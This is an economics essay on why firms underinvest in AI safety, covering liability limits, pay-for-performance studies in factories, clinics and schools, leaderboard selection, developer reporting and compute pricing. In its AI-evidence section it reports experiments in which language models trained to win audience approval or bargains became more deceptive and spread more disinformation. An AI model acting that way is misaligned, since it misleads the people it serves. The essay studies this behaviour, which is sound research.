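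Suppose accidents at the firm with $10 examples cost strangers three times as much as they cost the firm. Total losses are then $4 billion divided by the number of examples, and the best number for society is 20,000, but the firm still buys only 10,000. So a firm that bears a quarter of the harm buys half the ideal amount of safety data, at least when β is 1 and the firm's output stays the same. A designer could make a similar rough estimate for each type of accident by working out how much of the harm the seller bears through lost customers, refunds, fines or damages.

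Competition also works differently when strangers bear the harm. In Tsoy's model, competition encourages safety because accidents raise a firm's own costs. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who risk losing market share to less cautious rivals if they delay a release for more testing. Both accounts can be true of the same company, which may work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting customers while cutting short its tests of whether the chatbot helps with cyberattacks.

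Legal liability could make the company responsible pay some of the cost. But a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and several parties may share responsibility, including the developer, the company that built the application and the user. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with these problems.

### Losses larger than the firm

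Even a perfect court cannot collect money that a company does not have. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

A hypothetical AI developer is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. The developer can lose at most what it is worth, so it expects to pay 1 percent of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion. Its calculations leave out the other $9.9 billion, or 99 percent, of the expected harm.

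Suppose a safety measure costing $1 billion would halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $0.05 billion, so a developer that cares only about profit will not buy it. Shavell points out that such a company may also go ahead with a project that should not happen at all. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

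The figures above assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would accept the safety measure as proper care, buying it would remove the developer's whole expected payment of $0.1 billion. The developer would then pay up to $0.1 billion for the measure, which is twice as much as under strict liability but still a tenth of what the measure costs.

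The developer also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, which is everything it owns, and 99 percent of that would pay for losses it would never bear. This is one argument for making insurance mandatory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes judgment-proofness among the distortions that affect whether insurance reduces harm.

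One of Tsoy's results also depends on whoever is liable being able to pay. In an extension of the model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. But if a small firm would go bankrupt and the provider would not, moving the liability to the provider increases the amount that could be collected in damages.

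### Making rivals share the cost

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its compute, model size and AI revenue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also suggests spreading residual liability across the industry, so that victims receive compensation when the responsible company would go bankrupt.

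Friedman expects developers to watch one another more closely, because each would be paying for its rivals' mistakes. They might agree on outside audits or share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from competition law, to remove doubt about whether they are legal.

How much this would help depends on the industry's combined wealth. Five developers worth $10 billion each could together pay at most $50 billion, or 5 percent, of a $1 trillion loss. If each were worth $50 billion, they could pay $250 billion. Halving the 1 percent risk at one developer would then save the five of them $1.25 billion in expected payments, more than the $1 billion cost of the safety measure. But only $0.25 billion of this would go to the developer that has to install the measure, so its rivals would have to find out about the risk and then contribute money or apply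 pressure.

The formula is also weak because compute and revenue reflect a company's size much better than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its safety testing might owe the same share as before. A share based on compute would work much like a compute tax collected only after a disaster.

The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Friedman answers that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has used up its assets. He adds that companies can already leave losses beyond their assets to the public, whereas his scheme would move those losses to rivals that have the knowledge and motive to object. He acknowledges that requiring the responsible company to use up its assets first could bankrupt one that is close to an important safety discovery. His alternatives include a fixed monetary trigger and loans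 that the responsible company must repay.

Friedman's model is the US state guaranty funds, which pay the claims of failed insurance companies, and the evidence from them is less reassuring. Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996), in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, studied insurers around the time states created these funds, between 1969 and 1982, and found that their investments became riskier. The increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders. The funds already had the safeguard Friedman proposes, since they step in only after an insurer becomes insolvent, but it did not prevent this increase in risk.

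The comparison with AI is imperfect. As NBER's *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* explains, insurers collect premiums long before they pay claims, so selling policies is a way of borrowing from customers. A guarantee lets even a very risky insurer borrow on terms that don't reflect its chance of failing. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have chosen the developer or lent it anything, so they would exert little discipline for a guarantee to remove. A closer parallel would be investors or business customers who stopped checking a developer's safety because its rivals would pay the victims.

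## Weighing the evidence from schools, clinics and factories

A government or a client may decide to pay for safety when neither customers nor courts make it worth supplying. In the multitask model, paying for the measurable part of the work can damage the rest. Researchers have tested this prediction outside AI, mostly by studying work where they could measure something that the payer did not. People paid for measured results have neglected their other work, tampered with the measure, or continued to do the unrewarded work as before. In one large experiment, the unrewarded results improved.

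### Neglect

The cleanest test took place in five clock and electronics factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers a temporary bonus for speed. The workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of the finished goods and kept no record of who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced it to its maker.

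After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round, usually a day later, the two groups swapped. At one factory the offer was 0.2 yuan for every clock part beyond 700 an hour. Bonuses averaged about 40 percent of base pay.

| Workers' normal pay | Result | Baseline | Letter only | Bonus |
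|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (64 workers) | Units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| | Defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate (62 workers) | Units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
| | Defect rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

The defect rate is the number of errors divided by the number a worker could have made, since one unit can contain several. The main estimate is that the bonus raised this rate by 72 percent compared with the letter alone. It comes from a regression on logarithms, and workers made no errors in about a quarter of the hours, so it could depend on how the method treats zeros. Hong and colleagues report that changing this treatment did not alter the result. The raw average for all workers rose less, from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, and the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

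Only the workers on hourly wages traded quality for speed, a difference that Hong and colleagues (2018) kept in the published version. One explanation is that workers on piece rates were already close to their top speed, so the bonus changed little. But each factory chose its own pay system, and the piece-rate workers did different jobs with far fewer errors to begin with. Comparing the two groups therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing the bonus with the letter.

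The bonus may still have been good for the factories. In the time an hourly-wage worker took to complete 1,000 steps under the letter, with about 24 errors, the same worker completed roughly 1,310 under the bonus, with about 41 errors. Before subtracting the cost of the bonus, the factory gains unless one error does more damage than about 16 correct steps are worth. A badly packed clock seems unlikely to do that much damage.

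Neglect took longer to appear among British family doctors. In 2004 the government tied up to a quarter of their income to 146 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recorded blood pressure. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They followed 42 activities, 23 of which doctors were paid for, and projected achievement on each from its trend in the three years to early 2003. The table gives the gap between actual and projected achievement, in percentage points.

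| Type of care | First year of payments | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement (e.g. checking cholesterol) | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Neither unpaid group changed significantly in the first year, but both were significantly below projection by the third. Unpaid care kept improving, but more slowly than before. The largest shortfall was in osteoporosis, where practices gave recommended drugs to 59 percent of patients in the third year, compared with a projected 73 percent.

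Some of the first-year gain in paid care may reflect better record-keeping. Five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked, and practices could earn that money by writing down answers they already knew. Practices also earned nothing more for an activity once they reached an upper threshold, which most did for most paid activities in the first year. That may be one reason paid care then levelled off.

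The scheme began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no unpaid practices for comparison and had to assume that earlier trends would have continued. That assumption looks doubtful for activities that were already near 100 percent. By the third year, six of the 23 paid activities had also fallen below projection, five of them with projections above 93 percent. Three of the seven unpaid measurement activities that fell short had projections above 90 percent. The true loss may well be smaller than 5.6 points, although the osteoporosis result does not have this problem.

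Doran (2011), replying to critics, gave evidence against another possibility, that doctors cared more about the paid activities from the start. The four activities with the highest achievement before the scheme were ones it left out. He argued that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just as the payments began.

Six of the ten unpaid prescribing activities were about drugs that doctors should avoid giving to certain patients. Doran and colleagues suggest that a scheme built around recommended actions may have drawn attention away from avoiding harmful ones, which matters for anyone who wants to pay for safety. The evidence for this effect is thin, since results within the group varied widely and the average shortfall was small.

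### Gaming

In Chicago, some teachers and administrators cheated to raise pupils' test scores. The school system held back pupils with low scores and put the schools and teachers responsible on probation. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating of this kind occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year.

NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* reports that Jacob and Levitt used standardised test results from the third to seventh grades to look for systematic alteration of pupils' answer forms. Their method combined unexpected swings in a classroom's scores with suspicious patterns in its answers. A teacher who fills in the same run of correct answers for many pupils leaves both signs. The estimate is a minimum because a teacher who corrects only a few scattered answers may leave neither. When the city retested some classrooms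 under close supervision, scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged.

The estimate covers all cheating, some of which would presumably have happened without any pressure. But Jacob and Levitt also found that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to relatively minor changes in incentives. They were especially wary of bright-line rules. Under a fixed pass mark, a few extra points matter far more to a class just below the line than to one well above it, which gains nothing from them.

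Schools can also raise scores without breaking rules. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, collect several examples. Some Chicago schools moved more pupils into special education, and some Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on test days. Kentucky's teacher-incentive scheme was followed by gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined rewards, and by much smaller gains on another test. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.1 moves a middling pupil from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.)

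### No clear effect

Glewwe and colleagues evaluated an experiment in western Kenya, where a charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. They went to all upper-grade teachers at the schools with the best or most improved results in the district exams. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils out of the exams, the charity gave any pupil who missed one a score of 15 out of 100, or zero in English.

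By the second year, scores under the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools. About two-thirds of that gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. In most subjects the formula gave absent pupils 15 marks, and the average mark was 38, so a typical pupil who sat the exam added 23 marks without having learned anything more.

Pupils did no better on a separate exam that had no link to the prizes. Teachers were still absent about 20 percent of the time, and the dropout rate stayed the same. Schools held more exam-preparation sessions, however, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on those requiring a written answer. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but pupils reported no difference. If a buyer asks evaluators whether they have become more thorough,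 most will probably say yes too, even if their work has not changed.

The experiment showed no harm to scores on the exam not linked to prizes either. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.14 to +0.11, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The gain on the prize-linked exam disappeared the year after the programme ended.

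### Positive spillover

The strongest counter-evidence comes from 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial that randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's results, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school's results, and 100 to no bonus. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage-point rise in average maths and language scores, excluding the first five points in the first year. The average bonus was about 3 percent of annual salary.

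After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies. The bonuses did not cover those two subjects, and in the second year teachers knew in advance that the tests in them would not count.

The most likely reason pupils in bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus, is that better reading and maths made those subjects easier to learn. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for each pupil's progress in maths and language, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores, so teachers do not seem to have taught those subjects any better.

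The scheme was also hard to game. Outside teams ran the tests and marked them centrally the same day. Every pupil counted towards the average, including those who left before the final test, so ignoring or removing the weakest brought no advantage. About 30 percent of the questions tested familiar skills in an unfamiliar way, and pupils improved on these as much as on textbook exercises. Two cases of cheating were still detected in the second year, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis.

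Glewwe and colleagues suggested that pupils might only have become better at taking tests, a skill that would help in any subject. In maths and language, pupils gained about as much on other questions as on multiple-choice ones, which makes this explanation less likely.

### What separates the outcomes

Whether anyone can trace poor work to the person who did it seems to matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hossain and List at one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks that managers could check for quality. They also describe a journal that paid academic referees to submit their reports before a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. The referees' comments to authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. In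 both cases the quality of the work earned no extra pay, so being identifiable may have been enough to protect it.

Spare capacity is a less reliable guide. It might explain the Indian result, since a national survey had found a quarter of teachers absent on a given day and fewer than half teaching. But Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often, and their pupils showed no spillover. In Fujian, the workers whose quality suffered were those with the most room to speed up.

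What people do with the extra effort matters more. A packer who hurries has less time to check each box, but a child who learns to read in a language lesson can then read a science book. British doctors may fall between these two cases. Doran and colleagues cite earlier research on small groups of patients, which found some first-year improvement in care the scheme did not pay for when it was for conditions the scheme covered, and none for other conditions. A doctor who calls in a diabetic patient for a paid test can do an unpaid one at the same visit, but the extra appointment may leave less time for someone with osteoarthritis.

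The form of payment probably also contributed. The Kenyan charity rewarded the top schools in a contest, while the Indian scheme paid for every point of improvement. In the Indian experiment, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years and school-wide bonuses by 0.15, although the difference was only weakly significant. This fits Glewwe and colleagues' suggestion that modest group rewards encourage easy ways of raising the score. However, *Pay by Design*, which compares formulas for turning pupils' results into teachers' pay, found little earlier evidence on whether theoretically better schemes outperform simpler ones in practice.

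Bonuses do not always change even the outcome they reward. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite experiments in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay for teachers had no effect on pupils' learning. Some harm also takes time to appear. The British shortfall was not significant until the third year, and the Indian results reported here do not extend that far.

### From workers to AI markets

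Each case has a rough counterpart in AI, with at least one important difference.

| Case | Closest counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fujian factories | An evaluator paid per test, whose client cannot tell how carefully it looked | The bonus lasted about a day, and a packer has less professional reputation to lose |
| British family doctors | A public scheme that pays developers for a list of safety practices | The doctors' bonus had a ceiling, while revenue from a more capable model does not |
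| Chicago schools | A developer that runs and marks its own safety tests | Altering an answer form is plainly cheating, while training a model on material similar to the test may break no rule |
| Kenyan schools | A public ranking of models on a familiar set of tests | The prizes were small and temporary, while a high rank can be worth a great deal to a developer |
| Indian schools | A subsidy for one kind of safety research that also helps with others | Many of the teachers had time to spare, while a developer short of chips does not |

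These cases are more useful for evaluation contracts than for compute markets. In all five, an identifiable employer, government or charity set the reward and could have changed it, whereas no single payer sets the reward for capability research.

It is also harder to get more work out of compute than out of a teacher's day. Indian teachers raised scores by working harder during hours they already spent at school, but a GPU running at full capacity cannot do more, so scarce chips are more like the packers' time in Fujian. If the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, the Indian case is the better guide.

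Environmental auditing in Gujarat and Volkswagen's emissions tests are closer to an evaluation market than the schools, clinics and factories are, because in both a company had to satisfy a regulator about harm to other people. Poor work in those other settings mostly affected the pupils, patients and customers it was meant to serve.

The researchers' ability to detect neglect would be the hardest part of these studies to reproduce in AI evaluation. In the hourly-wage factories, errors occurred in 2 to 3 percent of possible cases, and showing that the bonus had increased them still required a secret inspection of every unit. Suppose a badly designed fee doubled an evaluator's chance of missing a catastrophic danger from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. An experiment with the usual standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power) would need about 23,000 evaluations under each fee to detect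 the change, and an independent way to identify the dangers the evaluator had missed.

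## Weighing the evidence from AI products and benchmarks

An AI model is easier to experiment on than a teacher or a packer. A researcher can copy it, train the copy to earn a reward, give both versions the same task and count the facts each one invents. These experiments can show whether the training caused a difference, but they usually use simulated customers instead of real ones. Studies of AI companies cover real products, but outsiders rarely see why a company made a choice, so causes are harder to identify.

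### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small, freely downloadable language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

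Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote its thoughts and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods, rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the message that most characters preferred and discarded the other. Text feedback did the same, but also trained the model to predict the characters' thoughts. They then tested each model on about 1,000 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content.

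According to their summary, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. A 7.5 percent rise in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split. The "6.3 percent increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of contests against its untrained version, and does not measure how many goods a shop would sell. The figures for harm are relative increases, which look very different beside the starting rates.

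| Harmful content | Before training | After training | Relative increase | Extra messages per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% | 3 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% | 13 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% | 33 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% | 31 |

The 12.5 percent increase added slightly more flagged messages than the 188.6 percent increase. The 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing is too small to trust. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged the same number from the trained model as from the untrained one, about 26 in 1,000, so the whole increase comes from the remaining check.

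The checker's mistakes also matter more when rates are low. When people labelled 20 messages for each type of harm, they agreed with GPT-4o on 16 to 18 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest pitches, that would account for 10 of the about 23 per 1,000 that it flagged before training. The rise in social media disinformation is much harder to attribute to such mistakes, since it was large and nearly the same in every check. But "disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. That includes a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also include a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim without a number.

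The summary also pairs results from different models. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7 percent increase in deceptive marketing, and the 14.0 percent increase came from a version that gained 5.9 points. In the election task, Llama gained 4.9 points, but both increases in harm came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures describe a single model. On that task, Llama gained 2.4 points with text feedback while its disinformation fell by 29 percent.

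El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Approval, populist rhetoric and deceptive marketing rose again. On average, however, election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Changing the simulated audience can therefore remove an effect, so the effect sizes are not a reliable guide to how real voters would respond.

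They tested one result on people. Survey participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. So the training made the pitches more persuasive, but the survey could not show whether honesty is profitable in the long run. A shopper who buys a "silicone" phone case and receives a plastic one can return it, write an angry review and avoid the seller in future. The simulated shopper sees two pitches, chooses once and never receives the product. In the multitask model's terms, the simulation leaves out reputation, one of the main things that might reward honesty without payment.

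The experiment shows that training changed the models, because each trained model differs from its baseline only in that training. It is weaker evidence that rewarding approval caused the change. Further training on a model's own writing might make it follow its instructions less closely, regardless of which messages the audience picked. Ruling that out would require a version trained on randomly chosen messages, but *Moloch's Bargain* compares its trained models only with untrained ones and with each other.

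A later bargaining experiment supports the same conclusion. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that agents trained only to get the best deal for themselves became more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. Their language stayed bland, but they deceived through offers that went beyond the point at which the other side should have walked away.

### Picking the best of many versions

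Developers can also seek a high score without training on the test, by building many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, made this possible. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a high rank brings developers publicity and customers.

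*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from universities. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

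If a developer tests many versions of a model, the one that scores highest may simply be lucky. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, as they should for identical models. It calculates that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive.

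A rough check supports the operators. After 3,000 votes, the typical chance error in a score is about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models should score a little over two such errors above the average, or about 14 points. That would raise its expected share of wins against an equal rival from 50 to 52 percent. The simulation by Singh and colleagues produced much larger gains, which their paper gives as 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note making the operators' case, objects that this result depends entirely on the assumed spread of the simulated scores.

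The differences between versions may also be real. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. LMArena sees no problem here, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is fair to the extent that voters can judge what matters. But a voter comparing two answers about a holiday itinerary learns nothing about whether either model would help someone break into a bank. If 27 versions differ in both appeal and caution, choosing by votes favours the most appealing version regardless of how cautious it is.

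Singh and colleagues did not measure caution, so their audit shows an opportunity to neglect it but does not show that anyone did. Their training experiment comes closer to showing neglect. They trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
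|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data probably caused the rise in ArenaHard wins, since nothing else about the training differed. MMLU scores fell slightly, but by less with 70 percent Arena data than with 30 percent. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so the drop could be noise. The result is better evidence of a distorted measure than of neglect, because a developer could double its win rate without making the model more knowledgeable. LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

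A high score on the leaderboard also brings a developer data that may help raise its next score. LMArena says it shows the best models to visitors more often, and each appearance can give the developer another real question to learn from. Singh and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34 percent of a day's contests, against 3.3 percent for the start-up Reka.

LMArena denies favouring anyone. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, that it published its testing policy in March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they build more. It promised to state its testing rule explicitly and, if more than 10 versions were in testing at once, to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in.

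### What developers leave out of their reports

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report of its test results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 of these release reports and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. They scored each for detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no mention of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret it.

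Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, but the sampling favored the third parties. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party evaluations by searching for each topic, so a study of bias entered the data because it covered bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it skipped. The trends within developers' reports are more informative than this comparison.

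| Quarter (number of models) | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 (4) | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| July–September 2023 (12) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| July–September 2024 (22) | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| July–September 2025 (11) | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.00 |

Environmental reporting has nearly disappeared. Reporting on bias fell sharply and then partly recovered in the last quarter. Reporting on labour was always sparse, and only 15 of the 186 release reports (8 percent) mention it. The quarterly averages mix different companies, so an influx of small developers with short reports could lower them even if no company reported less. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one. They saw similar trends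 at Google and Anthropic.

They interviewed 10 people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias was not a priority and that developers played it down in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Two interviewees said that sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to measure and because business customers fear for their reputations.

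Some of the reasons were practical. Interviewees complained that good tests for most of these topics do not exist, that designing them takes a long time, and that non-profits lack staff. Even a willing developer may struggle to estimate its emissions, because some cloud providers will not reveal where their data centres are.

This study shows only that reporting is thinnest where it earns developers least. Nobody changed what developers earned for reporting and measured the effect, and 10 interviews cannot establish an industry's motives. The environmental figures come closest to isolating the effect of incentives. Developers published them in 2022, so difficulty of measurement cannot fully explain why they stopped. Growing competition, fear of criticism and larger energy bills could each explain it, but the data do not show which of these mattered. Companies may also measure their emissions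 without publishing the results, so a missing figure does not prove that nobody measured them.

Third parties can supply some of what developers omit, for example by testing a released model for bias, but they need the developer to disclose how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned. Reuel and colleagues also recorded only how much detail a report gave, not how good its tests were. Outside checks are even scarcer among the evaluations that developers choose to cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 of these and found that 68 percent were internal.

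### Paying by the token

Companies that run language models for customers usually charge by the token, including reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A provider can have the model reason for longer, or write several answers and keep the best. This extra work during answering, called test-time compute, tends to improve answers and always increases the bill. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the provider decides how much test-time compute to use.

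In their example, each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user, and both providers charge 25 percent more than their costs. The profits and totals below follow from the figures in this example.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low compute | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| A, high compute | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
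| B, low compute | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| B, high compute | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider A's high mode adds accuracy worth $0.40 but costs an extra $0.75 to run, so it is wasteful. A chooses it anyway because its profit quadruples and the user still gets a better deal than from B. Competition reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, when users always pick the best offer, the strongest provider uses as much compute as it can while staying more attractive than its rival's best offer.

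They then simulated markets in which each provider ran a different small model to answer school mathematics questions. With nine providers whose models did not use long reasoning, overuse lowered the total benefit to users and providers by 16 percent. With three reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6 percent. The simulation used real token prices but assumed a 25 percent margin and a value for each correct answer. Other values gave similar results. The market model also holds the price per token fixed. If rivals undercut one another, the margin would shrink, reducing the reward for overuse.

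The paper proves that payment causes the waste in its model, but it does not use market data to test whether real providers behave this way. Such a test would require records of how much compute a provider used before and after it changed how it charged.

The proposed remedy is a reverse second-price auction, in which providers compete to sell and the runner-up's offer determines the payment. A user gives a platform some sample questions, and each provider bids a price and a quality, measured in dollars of value to the user. The platform picks the bid with the largest surplus, which is quality minus price, and the user pays the winner's quality minus the runner-up's surplus. Since the winner's own price doesn't affect what it receives, it has no reason to inflate that price. Each extra dollar of quality earns it one more dollar, so it adds compute only when the improvement is worth more than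 it costs.

In the example, A would bid its low mode at cost, with a gap of $1.15, and B would bid a gap of $0.50. The user would pay $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. The total benefit would rise from $0.80 to $1.15, but all of the increase would go to A, whose profit would rise to $0.65, while the user's gain would fall from $0.55 to $0.50. Users did better in the simulations. Among the nine providers, the winner generated 2 answers per question instead of the 16 that the ordinary market had settled on, the average price fell by about three-quarters, and users' gains rose by 29 percent. In the market for reasoning models, users' gains rose by 2.8 percent and providers' profits tripled.

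The auction works only if the platform can check quality, which is feasible for mathematics or code but much harder for advice. Artola Velasco and colleagues also warn that providers might collude, because each one's payment depends on the others' bids.

The auction could serve unpriced goals worse than token pricing does. Suppose A could add a check that stops its model from revealing strangers' private data. The check costs $0.05 per question and doesn't affect accuracy. Under token pricing, A bills the user $0.0625 for the check and makes a small profit, and the user still prefers A to B. Under an auction that scores only accuracy, A bears the full $0.05, so it would drop the check unless the platform counted privacy as part of quality.

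## Reading a compute-market design for the benefits it counts

Every auction chooses winners by a rule that in effect scores each possible outcome. When an auction sells raw GPU-hours, a benefit missing from the score cannot affect who gets them.

### Auctions for packages of chips

In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced plans for a financial market in GPU compute. OneChronos runs a trading system for US shares. Auctionomics designs auctions. Its co-founder Paul Milgrom shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics and co-wrote the 1991 multitask model.

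Their market would use combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages instead of single items. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, gives two reasons buyers of compute might want this. A job may need an unbroken stretch of time, and a buyer who prefers B200 chips may accept more hours on H100s at a slightly lower price.

Suppose a cluster is for sale on Monday and Tuesday, and three buyers submit these invented bids:

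| Bidder | Monday only | Tuesday only | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Hospital | $6,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Start-up | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

A computer compares the combinations of bids that can be accepted together. The developer's package is worth $10,000. The best alternative, with the hospital on Monday and the start-up on Tuesday, is worth $9,000, so the developer gets both days. If the start-up had offered $4,500 for Tuesday, it and the hospital would have won with a combined $10,500.

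If the days were sold separately, the developer would have to pay just over $6,000 to beat the hospital on Monday, and the hospital would then bid $5,000 for Tuesday. The developer would either pay more than $11,000 for two days worth $10,000 to it, or be left with a Monday it could not use.

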